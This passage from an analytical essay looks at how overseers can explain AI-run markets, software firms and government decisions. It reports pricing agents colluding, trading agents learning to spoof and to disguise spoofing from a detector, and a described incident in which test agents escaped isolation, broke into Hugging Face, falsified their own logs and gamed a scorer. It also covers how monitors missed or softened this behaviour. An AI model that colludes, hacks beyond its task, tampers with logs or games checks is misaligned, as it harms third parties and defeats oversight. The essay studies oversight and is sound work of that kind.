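In a settled market, the log would contain very little evidence of this. It would mostly contain steady high prices, with no messages and no punishments, because neither program cuts its price. High costs could produce the same prices. But an overseer who has both programs' tables can see the threat directly by looking up what each would charge if the other had just cut its price. She can also repeat the forced price cut. Either method gives her a good explanation, including what would have happened otherwise, but she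 needs the programs themselves as well as the log.

Q-learning has practical weaknesses for setting real prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid these problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

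A language model has no table of 3,375 entries to look up, but it does produce text. Fish and colleagues developed ways to analyse the agents' behaviour and identified worry about price wars as one reason for the high prices. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so a stronger test is to change one phrase in the instructions and run the market again. That is possible only if someone has kept the exact instructions and the model version. A competition authority that asked only for prices and invoices would not see the phrase in the instructions that affected the prices.

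Agents can also stop competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents decided how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them. In one firm's records, this looks like a business concentrating on what it does best. An overseer with the sales records of all the firms could see that the overlap had disappeared, but would still have to rule out ordinary reasons, such as differences in cost.

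German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, so researchers have an almost complete record of prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) used this record and found that in places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only where all of them had adopted pricing software. But nobody had recorded which stations used the software, so the researchers had to infer it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments. An extra field in the database for software use would have made that inference unnecessary, and an authority could have looked for the pattern as stations adopted the software.

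### Spoofing across several agents

Trading agents in simulated stock markets have learned to spoof, the offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty after the flash crash. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) reviews these simulations. In one, an agent whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. In another, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of offering both to buy and to sell. When researchers used a second model to detect spoofing, the first eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection.

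In this rare case, better analysis removed the obscurity, but the detector had a full view of a single trader. Suppose an agent places orders to buy 10,000 shares, sells 500 of its own when the price rises, and cancels the rest. One log contains the whole manoeuvre. Now suppose four agents each place and cancel orders for 2,500 shares, while a fifth sells the 500. The first four make no profit, and traders often cancel orders for good reasons. The fifth has only sold some shares at a good price. Kurshan and colleagues point out that a monitor attached to one agent could not detect this kind of spoofing, and that a firm would need to combine its order data to catch it.

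They propose monitoring in four layers. Controls attached to each model would react within milliseconds. Each firm would combine the data from all its models. Regulators would run their own agents to watch many firms for collusion or instability, and independent auditors would check the rest. A firm could find the five spoofing agents in its combined data if it owned all of them, but if each belonged to a different firm, only the regulators' agents would have a chance of finding them.

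Kurshan and colleagues claim too much when they say the spoofing case shows how the layers contain harmful behaviour in real time. They suggested where components that had worked in earlier simulations would fit, but they didn't run the combined system. The regulator's agents would receive anonymous, aggregated data to protect firms' secrets. Such data might show an unusual number of cancelled orders just before a sale, but probably not that the same person controlled the agents on both sides. The regulator's agents would flag the pattern, and a human investigator would then have to ask the firms for names. That is a reasonable way to raise an alarm, but the time to explanation would still depend on how quickly the firms handed over identified records.

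### Counting real payments

Live machine trade is still small, though its exact size is uncertain. The best public data come from x402, because its payments are on open ledgers. Hodge counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. He then excluded accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total by about half, to $25.6 million. The remaining transactions looked like commerce, but not necessarily by AI.

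A simple script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decided to buy it. Hodge therefore used two tests to identify agents. The looser one counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required activity over several months and either a listing in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the commerce (about $1.9 million) by the looser test and 0.6% (about $150,000) by the stricter one. The estimates differ more than twelvefold even though the ledger is complete and public. Even the higher one could be too low, because an agent that always bought one service at one price would look like a script.

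Other counts disagree by much more. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers every payment in August 2026 that used the same kind of signature. One contract for moving money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the total and had nothing to do with agents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026), using data from the analytics firm Artemis, removes test and artificial traffic and counts $15.0 million for x402's first eleven months. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* reports an Andreessen Horowitz investor's comparison of three totals for the same 30-day period.

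| Count | Period | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which agents $0.15–1.9 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | Higher, figure not in the article | $15.0 million |
| Blockport | One 30-day period | $24 million as reported, about $3 million as measured | $1.6 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the one contract |

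The published figures also contain small errors. Bitquery puts the agents' share for August at about $57,000, but that sum matches one loop of 5.7 million one-cent payments on the Polygon blockchain. A wallet on another blockchain, Base, paid about 0.7 cents 13.2 million times in 52 days, which adds roughly $55,000 a month. Visa says the average x402 payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents.

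Four Pillars (2026) reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. In a typical wash trade, the seller returns the buyer's money, which makes the service look busier than it is. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret because traders could change their behavior to evade them, as companies changed their wording to avoid the public list of negative words. Outsiders therefore can't check the filter that several of these estimates depend on.

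Private payment companies say even less about volume. Stripe reported that purchases by agents through its Link wallet had grown 38-fold in a month, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), but Stripe didn't say how many there were. People still had to approve each purchase. Mastercard's management told investors that volumes weren't yet significant but gave no figure, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). Inc. Russia (2026) reports that about 500 of Uber's 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October came through agents.

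China has the largest claimed volume. Alipay (2026) announced more than 120 million AI payments in one week in February, and in May it reported a total of 300 million. At least 40% of the total came in that one week, which suggests a burst rather than steady use. Alipay's examples are mostly of people ordering coffee or food by chatting with an AI. These are company figures, and no one appears to have published an independent count, or any count of trades in which AI agents decided for both the buyer and the seller. None of these figures would include the manufacturer's four thousand weekly contracts.

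### Identifiers, standard records and their price

In the simulations, researchers could usually work out joint behaviour that wasn't visible in any single log, because they had every participant's records and could rerun the market with one thing changed. This suggests that machine trade is hard to understand more because its records are divided among participants than because the agents themselves are unknowable. But the simulated markets were small, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of agents, so access to every record may not be enough in a market of thousands.

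Identifiers would make records easier to combine. If every payment record included the agent's identifier, Hodge wouldn't need two tests. If each agent's entry also listed its owner, an investigator could connect the five spoofing agents in one search. Identifying only the agent wouldn't help much, because the owner could register five agents. Public registers for agents on blockchains already exist, but Hodge says that listing is voluntary, most participants don't use them, and nobody verifies who owns each agent. Visa (2026) has announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified. In November 2026 it was still enlisting companies to test how merchants could recognise and authenticate agents' transactions.

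Other standards record what the buyer allowed. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* (2026) describes Google's AP2 protocol, in which a signed "mandate" specifies what an agent may do and within what limits. If the director's mandate allows up to 95 cents a box, software can verify that a purchase at 94 cents was within the limit, and an auditor can prove it later. But the mandate doesn't record why the agent paid 94 cents when other plants were paying 86.

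A shared order number would help more with finding causes, since one agent may hire another, which pays a third. Visa notes that there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong along such a chain. If every step carried the same number, an investigator could at least put the steps in order, much as the Consolidated Audit Trail links the parts of a split share order.

Nobody seems to have published what agent identifiers cost, but some related costs are known. CryptoSlate estimates that having a person confirm each payment uses 3 to 10 cents of their time at $25 an hour, which is more than many of the payments are worth. Network fees already take about a fifth of a typical payment on Base, according to Bitquery. Keeping records is much cheaper at scale. The audit trail costs $250 million a year, which would be less than two thousandths of a cent per record even if it handled only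 the 58 billion records a day that the SEC first expected. But a market that moves a few million dollars a month couldn't pay for a system of that size, so early standards will probably have to be simple and run on equipment that companies already have.

Good records can also help sellers keep prices high. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation could punish a price cut only because each saw the other's last price. Something similar happened among people in Denmark, where the competition authority began publishing individual concrete suppliers' actual prices in 1993, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and argued that publication had helped the suppliers coordinate. The purchasing director would gain if an authority could see what every cardboard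 supplier charges, but she would probably pay more if the suppliers' agents could see those prices too.

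## Records from companies that run on AI agents

Software companies keep the kind of shared record that trade between machines lacks. To change a program, a person or agent submits a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before somebody merges it into the main version. The company's system stores who wrote each change, who reviewed it, how long the review took and whether anyone later undid the change. AI multiplied output in software first, so these records give early evidence of what people do when they suddenly have much more to read.

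### Twice as many changes

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, after excluding the effect of changes that affected everyone at the company. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

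The company also had more active developers, so its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times the earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer. AI reviewers filled most of the gap.

| Pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
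| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Suppose the company used to handle 100 pull requests a week and now handles 310. On these percentages, the number that a person commented on would rise from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed would rise from 11 to about 99. People were doing more close reading, but unreviewed work was growing much faster, similar to what Catalini and colleagues' model predicts for checked and unchecked work.

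The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who approve a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but this pattern looks more like reviewers running out of time.

Review also slowed down where people still reviewed changes closely. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision, and drew about 9% more comments, than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among merged changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them were skipping close human review, so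 a manager who looked only at the overall figure would have wrongly thought that reviewers had caught up.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With a 180% increase, each release has a little over twice as much coding activity behind it as before. Slow review could be holding releases back, or companies may have no use for more of them. An overseer who counted only releases would see modest growth and miss how much more work an engineer would have to go through to explain each one.

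### What a flat revert rate shows

Programmers revert a change when they undo it after merging, usually because it broke something. If hurried or automated review had let many more bad changes through, reverts should have become more common. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at He and colleagues' company.

The growth in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the records don't show whether they repaired old code or new AI-written code. He and colleagues therefore checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have done more work overall, without spending a much larger share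 of it on repairs.

This is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But people have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it. If 2% of changes are faulty and people notice half of those faults in time, they revert 1% of changes. If the faulty share doubles to 4% and people notice only a quarter, they still revert 1%. The second case is plausible because fewer people were reading the code. He and his colleagues add that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

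A flat revert rate is even weaker evidence of comprehension. When a website goes down, an engineer can undo the latest change without knowing what went wrong. Code review also used to spread knowledge, because a colleague who read a change learned how that part of the program worked. If an AI reviews the change instead, it may catch as many mistakes, but no colleague learns the code. The company may not notice this loss of knowledge until a fault appears in code that nobody can explain.

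*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing understanding directly. A company could, for example, pick merged changes at random, ask the engineers responsible what would happen if each change were removed, and check their answers in a test copy of the program. Repeating this every quarter would show whether understanding was falling, which a count of reverts cannot show.

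### Review at other organisations

He and colleagues studied one company, which had many new projects and no limit on its spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that work on AI, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period. Throughout the period, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The review rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor removes the difference, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

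The review rate fell below 30% among the contributors that the paper calls fleet operators, who are apparently the heaviest users of agents. In repositories that were active throughout, their rate fell only to about 40%. In early 2024, before agents were in use, the same group's rate was about 50%, already lower than other contributors', so AI seems to have widened an existing gap.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. They skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes, compared with 8% to 14% of people's changes, depending on the type. Review of agents' work was becoming more common over time. Reviewing riskier changes more often is sensible and gives some support to the optimists, but tests are an odd thing to leave unread because companies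 rely on them to check the code that nobody reads.

Open-source projects seem to ration review less sensibly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of their pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members.

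The time a project takes to merge a change isn't a good substitute for these measures, because a reviewer can finish quickly either by understanding the change or by not reading it. Differences in tasks can also distort comparisons. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' changes faster than people's on average, but He and colleagues, who compared changes of similar size, found the opposite. Agents in the first study may have had smaller and simpler tasks.

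AI reviewers don't appear to approve other machines' work automatically. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied an AI reviewer from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. At any given moment, projects were 21.5% less likely to merge a change that a bot had written and the AI had reviewed than one the AI hadn't reviewed. They were 4.2% more likely to merge a change that a person had written and the AI had reviewed. The bots' changes may have been worse, and the figures don't show whether the AI's comments helped anyone understand the changes.

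### A million new lines

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner, its co-founder, who now works at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel and rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Two AI reviewers, told to look for faults, checked each set of changes. Nothing compiled at first, and the agents spent roughly another 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

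The port took 11 days and added more than a million lines. At ten lines a minute, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes an account in which Sumner raises this problem himself. Sumner's answer starts with a suite of a million automated checks that don't depend on the programming language, so the same checks could run on the old version and the new. He also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' reports himself. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the procedure the agents were following. He was trying to understand the process that produced the code, which is much smaller than the code itself.

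The old program helped with comprehension as well as verification. Sumner noticed early on that the Rust code closely matched the Zig code, so engineers who know the old version can probably still navigate the new one. They gained that understanding over years of writing Bun themselves, and it will be less useful for features that agents write from scratch.

Users mostly had to trust the result. Willison searched the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded on 19 July that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Many people would have noticed if it had been failing in obvious ways, but, like a flat revert rate, that doesn't show whether anyone could quickly explain an unusual failure.

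Few AI-run operations have such a good answer key. If the purchasing director replaced her agent, she could give both versions last quarter's offers and compare their first replies. She couldn't compare whole negotiations, because suppliers would have responded differently to a different reply. Anthropic says its developers used Claude to move ten code packages to new languages in one month. Anthropic sells Claude and chose which projects to describe, so those ports don't show how often such attempts fail.

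### Nine days to find the attacker

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, while isolated from each other and from the internet. The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

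| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board | −46 |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue | −14 |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face began | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | 9 |
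| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports | 46 |

The agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Nobody could have explained the attack in time to stop it. Hugging Face ended it by cutting off access, which didn't require knowing whose agents they were.

OpenAI learned of its own role partly by accident. An alert on 19 July led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and they contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the credentials OpenAI wanted cancelled had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection within a day of comparing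 notes.

But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The staff who responded on 27 June had already worked out that agents were using a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't recognise its significance in early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The main problem wasn't a shortage of records, since agents wrote openly in their logs that they were acting outside their task. An AI that read the logs as they came in would probably have found plenty to report, and OpenAI now plans to monitor agents' reasoning in this way. It couldn't have relied on the agents to raise the alarm, since METR found at most six that considered alerting a person and none that tried.

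### How investigators read the logs

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 3 million tokens, one person would need about 130 years to read them all at the speed assumed earlier for prospectuses. AI could go through them once in about ten minutes at the fastest rate OpenAI allowed.

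The investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with logs. The model rated and explained each passage it found. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators also read many messages themselves, along with passages the AI had picked out. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, or about $300 a transcript.

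This work changed the explanation for the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR found that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the required answers anyway. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Hugging Face couldn't have learned what the agents believed from its own records, which showed only their actions.

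METR says an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, but it also reports that the AI made mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was often biased toward the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and the AI's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI to review that summary, it replied that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was.

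Some of these errors may come from the shared blind spots that worry Catalini and colleagues, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

The results also depended on how the investigators worded their questions. With a strict definition, the AI found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions that included some other kinds of tampering gave about 50%. An early search for deception missed that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own logs. A later search found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and still missed at least one case. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents meant to fool a scorer they imagined, not human investigators.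 Even so, an overseer can't assume an agent's log is accurate if the agent has a reason to alter it.

The investigators' understanding of the attack depended as much on access to records as on reading speed. After two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to hold only around 30% of the activity related to the attack, so reading them faster would still have produced an incomplete account. They learned of the successful falsifications on the third visit, when OpenAI provided a much fuller set. To test whether that set was complete, they had AI trace 100 random messages back to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely agent behind another six.

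AI let three people attempt what would have been 130 years of reading, but their own attention became the next limit. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and often didn't highlight what was most important. For three of the twelve searches, including one about how agents organised themselves into teams, the investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

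### What stayed unexplained

The final reports described in detail what the agents did and gave a plausible account of their goals, but explained much less about what caused the behaviour. OpenAI says the main model had learned persistence and teamwork in training, when agents already had an unintended message board. Those facts suggest a cause but don't establish it, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, could take weeks or months.

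No one tested how the incident would have gone under different conditions. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, so neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could run it again with one thing changed. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. METR thought one of these safeguards, the filters on hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no mandate to check.

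Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, but doesn't know what. It therefore can't say how much further they would otherwise have gone before Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

OpenAI also influenced what the investigators could explain. It set the dates and agreed on the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that any removals not marked in the report were unimportant to its conclusions. It also admits that, when drafting, it sometimes considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outside researchers.

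### Incidents that nobody noticed

The attack on Hugging Face is on record because the company noticed it. OpenAI's report also describes agents using other people's exposed credentials to set up pages on Hugging Face's site in late May, in what seems to have been an unrelated training run. OpenAI might never have disclosed that activity without the larger incident. In another case, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered only in August, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

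Records can't include undiscovered incidents, even as open cases, so an average time to explanation based on known incidents is likely to be too short. Changes in the average can also be misleading. If AI monitors began to uncover old, well-hidden incidents, the average would rise even though oversight had improved.

Overseers could estimate how many incidents nobody noticed by comparing companies' lists of incidents with outsiders' lists. Suppose companies notice 20 incidents that their own agents caused in a year, outsiders notice 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The companies have then caught two-thirds of the incidents that outsiders know about. If they catch the same share of all incidents, there were 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so nobody noticed the other five. The true number of unnoticed incidents is probably higher, because a dramatic attack is likely to end up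 on both lists while a quiet one may end up on neither. For this method to work, companies would have to share their complete lists, including incidents that no outsider has asked about.

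## Government decisions and filings at high volume

Public agencies often have to give reasons for their decisions and show a court the record behind them, while companies can usually keep their lists of incidents private. These duties should make government one of the easier large operations to understand, though Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that in the United States they have also made government harder to understand.

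Caputo's history begins with the railways in the late nineteenth century, when judges and state legislators didn't know enough about the business to say what a fair freight rate was. Congress created an expert commission in 1887 and later gave it the power to set rates. Its experts could handle the problem, but judges couldn't tell whether their economic analysis was right. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. Government has to become more sophisticated to deal with new technology, and its overseers then lose track of what it is doing. He quotes Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens on a highly technical air-pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

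Courts and Congress responded by checking procedure instead. They required agencies to publish proposals, collect comments, answer objections and keep a record of it all. Each requirement made individual decisions easier to review, but as requirements accumulated, the whole system became slower and harder to follow. Caputo calls this burden a "scrutability tax". His example is a recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air, which took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble where the law requires a "concise general statement".

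Caputo sees the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to make government simple enough to understand again. In 2024 the Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies about what laws mean, and in June 2026 it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. He agrees that agencies have become too hard to understand, but points out that having judges answer technical questions doesn't make the questions less technical.

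### Why AI might break the pattern

Earlier technologies, such as punch cards and computers, produced more records for the same scarce experts to read. Caputo thinks AI can do some of the reading. At two minutes each, one person would need more than eleven working years to read 700,000 comments. An AI could group them by objection, and the agency could answer each group once. A congressional aide could ask an AI which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and how the conclusion would change if the agency had given less weight to future harms.

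He proposes three changes to the law to govern agencies' own use of AI. An agency would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would record what the system is for, how much say a person has, where its data came from, how well it performed in tests, how it has changed, and which official is responsible for it. If a supplier kept anything secret, the agency would have to explain what was missing.

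Caputo would also require an agency to announce and explain any material change to a system, while minor updates would need only an entry in the log. Suppose a system for disability claims relied mainly on applicants' work history, and after retraining relies mainly on medical evidence. Caputo would treat this as a material change because applicants now need different evidence to succeed, even if the share of approvals stays the same.

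Finally, he would have courts defer to audits rather than to expertise. If independent auditors confirmed that an agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard, judges would presume the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. People could still win a case by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed.

### How far one audit can stretch

Caputo expects oversight to cost less per decision as agencies grow, because one audit of a system can cover all the decisions it makes. He is almost certainly right if only the number of decisions grows. If an audit costs $3 million and the system decides a million claims a year, the audit costs $3 a claim. At ten million claims, it costs about 30 cents a claim, since the auditors need hardly any more test cases.

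But the number of audits depends on how many systems an agency has and how often they change. An agency that goes from five systems with one material change each a year to fifteen with four changes each needs 60 audits a year instead of five. If each audit costs the same, auditing then costs more per decision unless the number of decisions has also grown twelvefold. The increase in cost would be smaller in practice because auditors could reuse many of their old tests, but nobody has measured by how much.

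Caputo says his plan works only if the resources needed for oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the two grow in proportion, he says, the dossier will be one more layer of procedure. He is hopeful partly because he thinks checking generally takes fewer resources than producing. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to take more resources than producing when machines can't check the work.

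The plan also leaves judges with much the same kind of task as before, confirming that an agency followed the audit standard while auditors examine the system. But an audit that finds a 2% error rate doesn't show whether a particular person lost her disability benefit by mistake. Caputo suggests that AI could write her an individual explanation, but admits that it might cite reasons that played no part in the decision. An agency that keeps each version of its system can test the explanation by rerunning the case, which nobody can do with a human official. Some automated decisions could therefore be easier to explain than human ones.

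His hopes for shorter documents seem less secure. He says agencies write long explanations because they expect lawsuits, and well-funded groups look for objections the agencies failed to answer. AI will help those groups find more objections. An agency's lawyers might then use AI to write 400 pages instead of 200.

### A register of 3,611 systems

US federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611, of which 445 are "high-impact", which roughly means that AI is the principal basis for an important decision. An overseer can use the inventory to learn which agency uses AI for what, and so whom to question. But an entry for a system that screens a million claims would be about as long as one for a chatbot that answers routine questions, and neither would explain any individual decision.

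Agencies must describe the tests, monitoring and appeals for high-impact systems, but many haven't. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts only 16 systems with a stated appeal process. Agencies report on themselves, so a blank entry may mean only that the agency didn't fill in the form. The Justice Department says its list is incomplete because it withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

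Even the inventory's growth rate is hard to determine. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* gives 1,757 uses for 2024, which means the total more than doubled in a year. Brookings puts the increase at 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024, and thinks clearer reporting instructions explain some of the increase. Many entries also lack a permanent identifier that would let an overseer follow a system from year to year.

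Brookings matched more than a thousand entries by name and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the most serious category, usually on the grounds that AI wasn't the "principal basis" for the decision. That reason is weak if the official who formally decides accepts nearly all of the AI's recommendations.

These gaps are a bad sign for a much longer dossier. Caputo would answer that courts could enforce the dossier, and that agencies would want the deference that comes with a good audit. Both would be stronger incentives than agencies have now.

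### Dividing by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in July 2015 to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010, was far simpler than any of these systems. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's income evenly over a longer period. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the software would calculate that she had been overpaid and owed money.

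According to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a formal inquiry, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero.

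Many people had understood the flaw much sooner. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight bodies held inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging, yet the scheme continued. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She also found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

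So the complexity of the rule was not the obstacle. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the report's release, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, says that ministers dismissed or ignored warnings for almost five years. The statement came from a government whose opponents had run the scheme, but the tribunal decisions and the early criticism support its account. Better analysis does little to help when officials already have an adequate explanation and don't act on it.

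Some of the failure did come from poor comprehension. A tribunal decision could cancel one person's debt while the scheme carried on for everyone else. An official with an AI reader and access to the decisions could have found out in a day how often tribunals were rejecting averaging. An audit of the kind Caputo proposes could have compared the averaged incomes with payslips for a few hundred people and measured how often the debts were wrong. Judges would have had good reason to suspect an agency that refused such an audit. But a register limited to AI might have missed Robodebt altogether, because the scheme averaged incomes by dividing them by 26, which doesn't involve AI.

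Finding out who had known what was also much harder than seeing what was wrong with the rule. The government gave the commission more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified. At one minute per document, one person working full time would need about eight years to go through them all. AI could have made the document review much faster.

### Twenty pages about a missed bin

Community Legal Centres Australia says that some people who received Robodebt letters couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. A chatbot might have helped them object. People around the world now use chatbots to write complaints, and many of the bodies that receive these complaints are struggling.

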